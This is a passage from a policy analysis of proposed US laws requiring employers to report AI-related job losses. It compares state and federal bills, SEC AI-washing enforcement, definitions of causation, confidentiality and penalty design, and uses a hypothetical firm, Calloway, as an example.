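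Connecticut's wording has one advantage over New York's checkbox because employers have to answer whether the answer is yes or no. In New York, an empty box can mean either "no" or that the employer's lawyers think it doesn't have to answer.

### Reports on more than layoffs

Two proposals would also cover jobs that disappear without a layoff. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. Reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of that date. The Labor Department would decide which private companies to include. House members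 introduced their own version in June 2026.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require yearly reports from listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. These employers would report jobs lost and created because of AI, changes in hours, and positions they chose not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also explain why they use AI and how people oversee it. The state would publish totals by industry, region and company size.

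The act passed in June by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by September 4, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and Giella's December 3 list of state rules didn't include it. In November Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have made chatbots warn users about errors, calling it inflexible and possibly unconstitutional (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). Her constitutional objection concerned artistic content, so it wouldn't apply to a report on headcount, but her objection to a single rule for everyone might.

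### Better surveys and shared usage data

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill by Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, relies mostly on government statisticians. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office, it would improve the questions about AI in federal surveys, give researchers easier access to government data, and set up voluntary partnerships through which companies would share anonymized data on AI use. The bill's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), would also require the Labor Department to forecast employment by occupation, with a range of uncertainty around each figure. At a workshop, experts who disagree about AI would try to rank the proposed datasets by how much forecasters would learn from each. Few of the other proposals include a step for judging whether the data are worth collecting.

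The bill would also require employers to estimate in layoff notices what percentage of the lost jobs was due to AI, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. That would improve on the Challenger count, which assigns each layoff a single cause. If a company had already planned to cut 10% of its staff and AI raised the cut to 40%, it would report that AI accounted for 75% of the lost jobs.

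Warner's other bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which he introduced with Ted Budd in April, would set up voluntary reporting. AI developers and their large business customers could send the Labor Department totals showing how much people use AI for tasks such as writing, coding and research, broken down by place and age group. The department would combine these totals in a public database without naming the contributors. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, which would make them less useful to competitors.

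*Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Act's supporters. In it, OpenAI's Chan Park called the Act "a practical, bipartisan approach to understanding AI's economic impacts". The Act would place little burden on OpenAI, which could decline to take part or leave out whatever its contracts make confidential.

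Unlike developers' own reports, a combined count wouldn't change when customers switch developers, but only if the developers take part and sort conversations in the same way. The contract exception is a bigger weakness, because large employers usually negotiate contracts that keep their data confidential. The database could therefore cover private and small-business use well but big companies poorly.

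The bill also forbids federal agencies to draw adverse conclusions about companies that don't take part. In the unravelling argument, companies disclose because others will assume the worst if they don't. Here the public wouldn't even know which companies had stayed out, so nothing would push a developer with unwelcome data to join.

The table shows what each rule would have revealed about Calloway, which laid nobody off but left 20 jobs unfilled, perhaps half of them because of AI.

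| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What officials would learn about Calloway |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 951 | Law, in force from July 2027 | Nothing |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Nothing |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed, no signature reported | About 10 jobs unfilled because of AI, once a year |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | The same, every quarter |
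| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Bill in Congress | Better survey answers |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Bill in Congress | Its letter-writing, if its AI supplier took part, as part of a total |

The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. Their sponsors could introduce them again. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House, already has sections on voluntary reporting, survey questions and layoff notices. Some of the work may not need a new law. According to FedScoop, the Labor Department was close to launching its own AI workforce hub when Warner introduced the transparency bill.

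### Penalties for false claims

The SEC doesn't require companies to report their AI use, but it can punish those that lie to investors about it. In its first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their personal data to improve its investment predictions. In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, over fundraising of at least $21 million. In April 2025, it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers completed them by hand.

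The SEC also acted against a listed company, Presto Automation, in January 2025. Presto sold an AI system that took drive-through orders and said it removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. The SEC didn't fine Presto, partly because of the company's poor finances.

In the Nate and Presto cases, the company's own records could disprove its claim because they showed who had entered the orders. No such record exists for "AI raised our productivity by 10%" or "we cut these jobs because of AI". The cases probably deter companies from claiming to have AI systems that don't exist. They do much less to stop companies with real systems from exaggerating what those systems achieve, which is the error that matters most to forecasters.

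The fines are also small. Li's estimate implies that an unusually AI-heavy earnings call adds about $20 million to the value of a $10 billion company, roughly 90 times Delphia's fine. Shareholder lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, as are criminal charges like those against Nate's founder.

Stricter enforcement could also remove true statements. Suppose 20 companies want to publish a figure for their AI gains, and five of the figures are false. If the companies' lawyers can't tell which, they may cut all 20, and forecasters would lose the 15 true ones.

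### What counts as a job lost to AI

Legislators have tried several tests for when AI is responsible. Connecticut uses "related to" and the Clarity Act uses "substantially due". California settled on "in whole or in substantial part", after earlier versions of its bill used "directly and primarily due" and then "caused in whole".

Suppose 100 companies announce layoffs. AI is the only cause at 5, a major cause at another 15 and a minor cause at 40 more. If the rule covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI, 5% of the companies would report AI layoffs. With a "substantial part" standard, 20% would, and with a "related to" standard, 60% could. A forecaster who compared Connecticut with California could therefore find a threefold difference even if the two economies were identical.

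Critics argue that employers can't apply any of these tests. The Post-Journal reports that George Borrello, a New York state senator who voted against the act, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. The question is fair, and Calloway's finance chief couldn't answer the equivalent one about her 20 unfilled jobs.

Officials could partly answer the objection by publishing worked examples. The PREPARE Act would give the Labor Department 300 days to issue guidance. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). If every employer used the same imperfect test each year, the trend could still be useful, as it is with the BTOS.

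Employers could also answer a narrower question, such as whether they would have refilled the job without AI, and give a range instead of a single number. "Between 5 and 15" is a more honest answer from Calloway than "10", though it would still be a guess under any definition.

### Public names or confidential totals

New York would publish only totals. The Clarity Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish the underlying data too, and it requires confidentiality procedures only for private companies. Unless the department decided otherwise, Calloway's competitors might be able to look up its answers every quarter.

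Companies object that such reports give away business secrets. How much they give away depends on what companies have to report. A competitor gains little from learning that Calloway left 10 jobs unfilled, but California's notices will show which tasks a company has automated and with what kind of AI. Companies that use AI effectively have the most to lose, as the proprietary cost models predict.

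Companies also seem to admit more AI job losses when their answers are confidential, judging by their responses to the Census Bureau and the blanks employers left on New York's form. A public register would therefore probably miss many of these losses.

There is still a case for public notices, because workers need to know whether to look for the same kind of job or retrain, and they can't learn that from a statistical total. A state could serve both purposes by keeping the public layoff notice short and collecting the detailed figures on a confidential form that only statisticians and approved researchers see. The drawback is that outsiders could no longer check a particular company's answers, so the agency would have to check them.

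### Getting an honest answer

New York's act would fine companies $500 a day for not filing, or about $182,500 for a full year. A company that files a form full of zeros would avoid that fine. The Clarity Act contains no penalties. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the Labor Department could only seek a court order against a contributor that had knowingly misrepresented its data.

Suppose that admitting to AI job losses costs a company $1 million in bad publicity. If officials audit 2% of reports and catch every false one they audit, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter false reports. If the reports were confidential and admitting the losses cost $10,000 in staff time and worry, the fine would only have to exceed $500,000. Confidentiality would therefore greatly reduce the fine needed.

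Auditors wouldn't always catch a false report, because they would have to prove why a company left a job unfilled. But they could easily check how many people the company employs, how many vacancies it closed and what it spends on AI subscriptions.

Badly designed rules can also encourage companies to keep quiet. In California, only an employer that attributes its layoffs to AI has to supply the extra details and put the words "technology displacement" at the top of the notice. An employer that blames weak sales has less to write and nothing to explain to reporters. Lawyers may even advise managers not to study how many jobs AI has eliminated, so that they can truthfully say they don't know. If Calloway's finance chief writes a memo estimating that AI eliminated 10 jobs, an auditor or a union's lawyer could later use it against the company.

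Officials could reduce this problem by asking every employer the same questions, so that no company gets a shorter form by giving the convenient answer. They could also protect companies from liability for estimates made in good faith, much as securities law protects forecasts. These changes wouldn't make managers curious about AI's effects, but they would give them less reason to avoid finding out.

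### Which companies should report

Business groups most readily object to the cost. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* calls SB 951's requirements burdensome, and Borrello said the New York act was "very onerous". The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimated that the bill's April version, which was broader than the final law, would also cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run.

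Much of the cost of reporting is the same for companies of any size. A yearly report that took 40 hours of work at $75 an hour would cost $3,000. That is trivial for Amazon but about a quarter of the $12,500 that the median small company in the CFO Survey expected to spend on AI in 2026.

A company-size threshold like New York's would exempt nearly all companies and still cover almost three-quarters of the workforce. The reported totals would be biased toward job losses, because mainly large companies expect AI to cut jobs. A yearly survey of a random sample of small companies could correct for that.

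Borrello suggested that the Labor Department simply survey employers. A compulsory survey of a few thousand companies would give national figures nearly as precise as reports from every company, at a fraction of the cost. Reports from every large employer are worth the extra cost mainly for detail on particular regions and industries, where a sample would include too few companies. The Clarity Act allows this approach by letting the department collect the answers through an existing survey.

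### Letting wage records show the effect

Employers already report every worker's pay to their state each quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't collect the worker's occupation. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told the Senate hearing that collecting it would show which jobs are growing or shrinking. She also testified that the government doesn't routinely link business surveys to hiring and earnings data, and she recommended doing so.

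At present, wage records would show only that Calloway shrank from 1,000 workers to 980. Suppose 18 of the 20 unfilled jobs were claims handlers' jobs. If the records included occupations, they would show that the number of handlers fell from 400 to 382, or 4.5%, while the number of other workers fell from 600 to 598. If the number of handlers fell by 2% at similar companies that told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI, the difference would be 2.5 percentage points, or 10 jobs, and nobody at Calloway would have had to explain why the company left jobs unfilled.

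Calloway's lost client would distort this comparison, but such events would mostly cancel out across hundreds of companies, unless companies that adopt AI are also more likely to be in trouble. Adding an occupation code also takes employers some effort, but they already know each worker's job title, whereas they can only guess at AI's effect.

Under the PREPARE Act, the Census Bureau would start by tracking how workers move between jobs in at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. It could use pilot projects in which states add job titles to wage records. Forecasters could then see whether former claims handlers were finding similar work elsewhere or leaving the occupation. The bureau would have 18 months to publish the first figures, so they might not appear until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.
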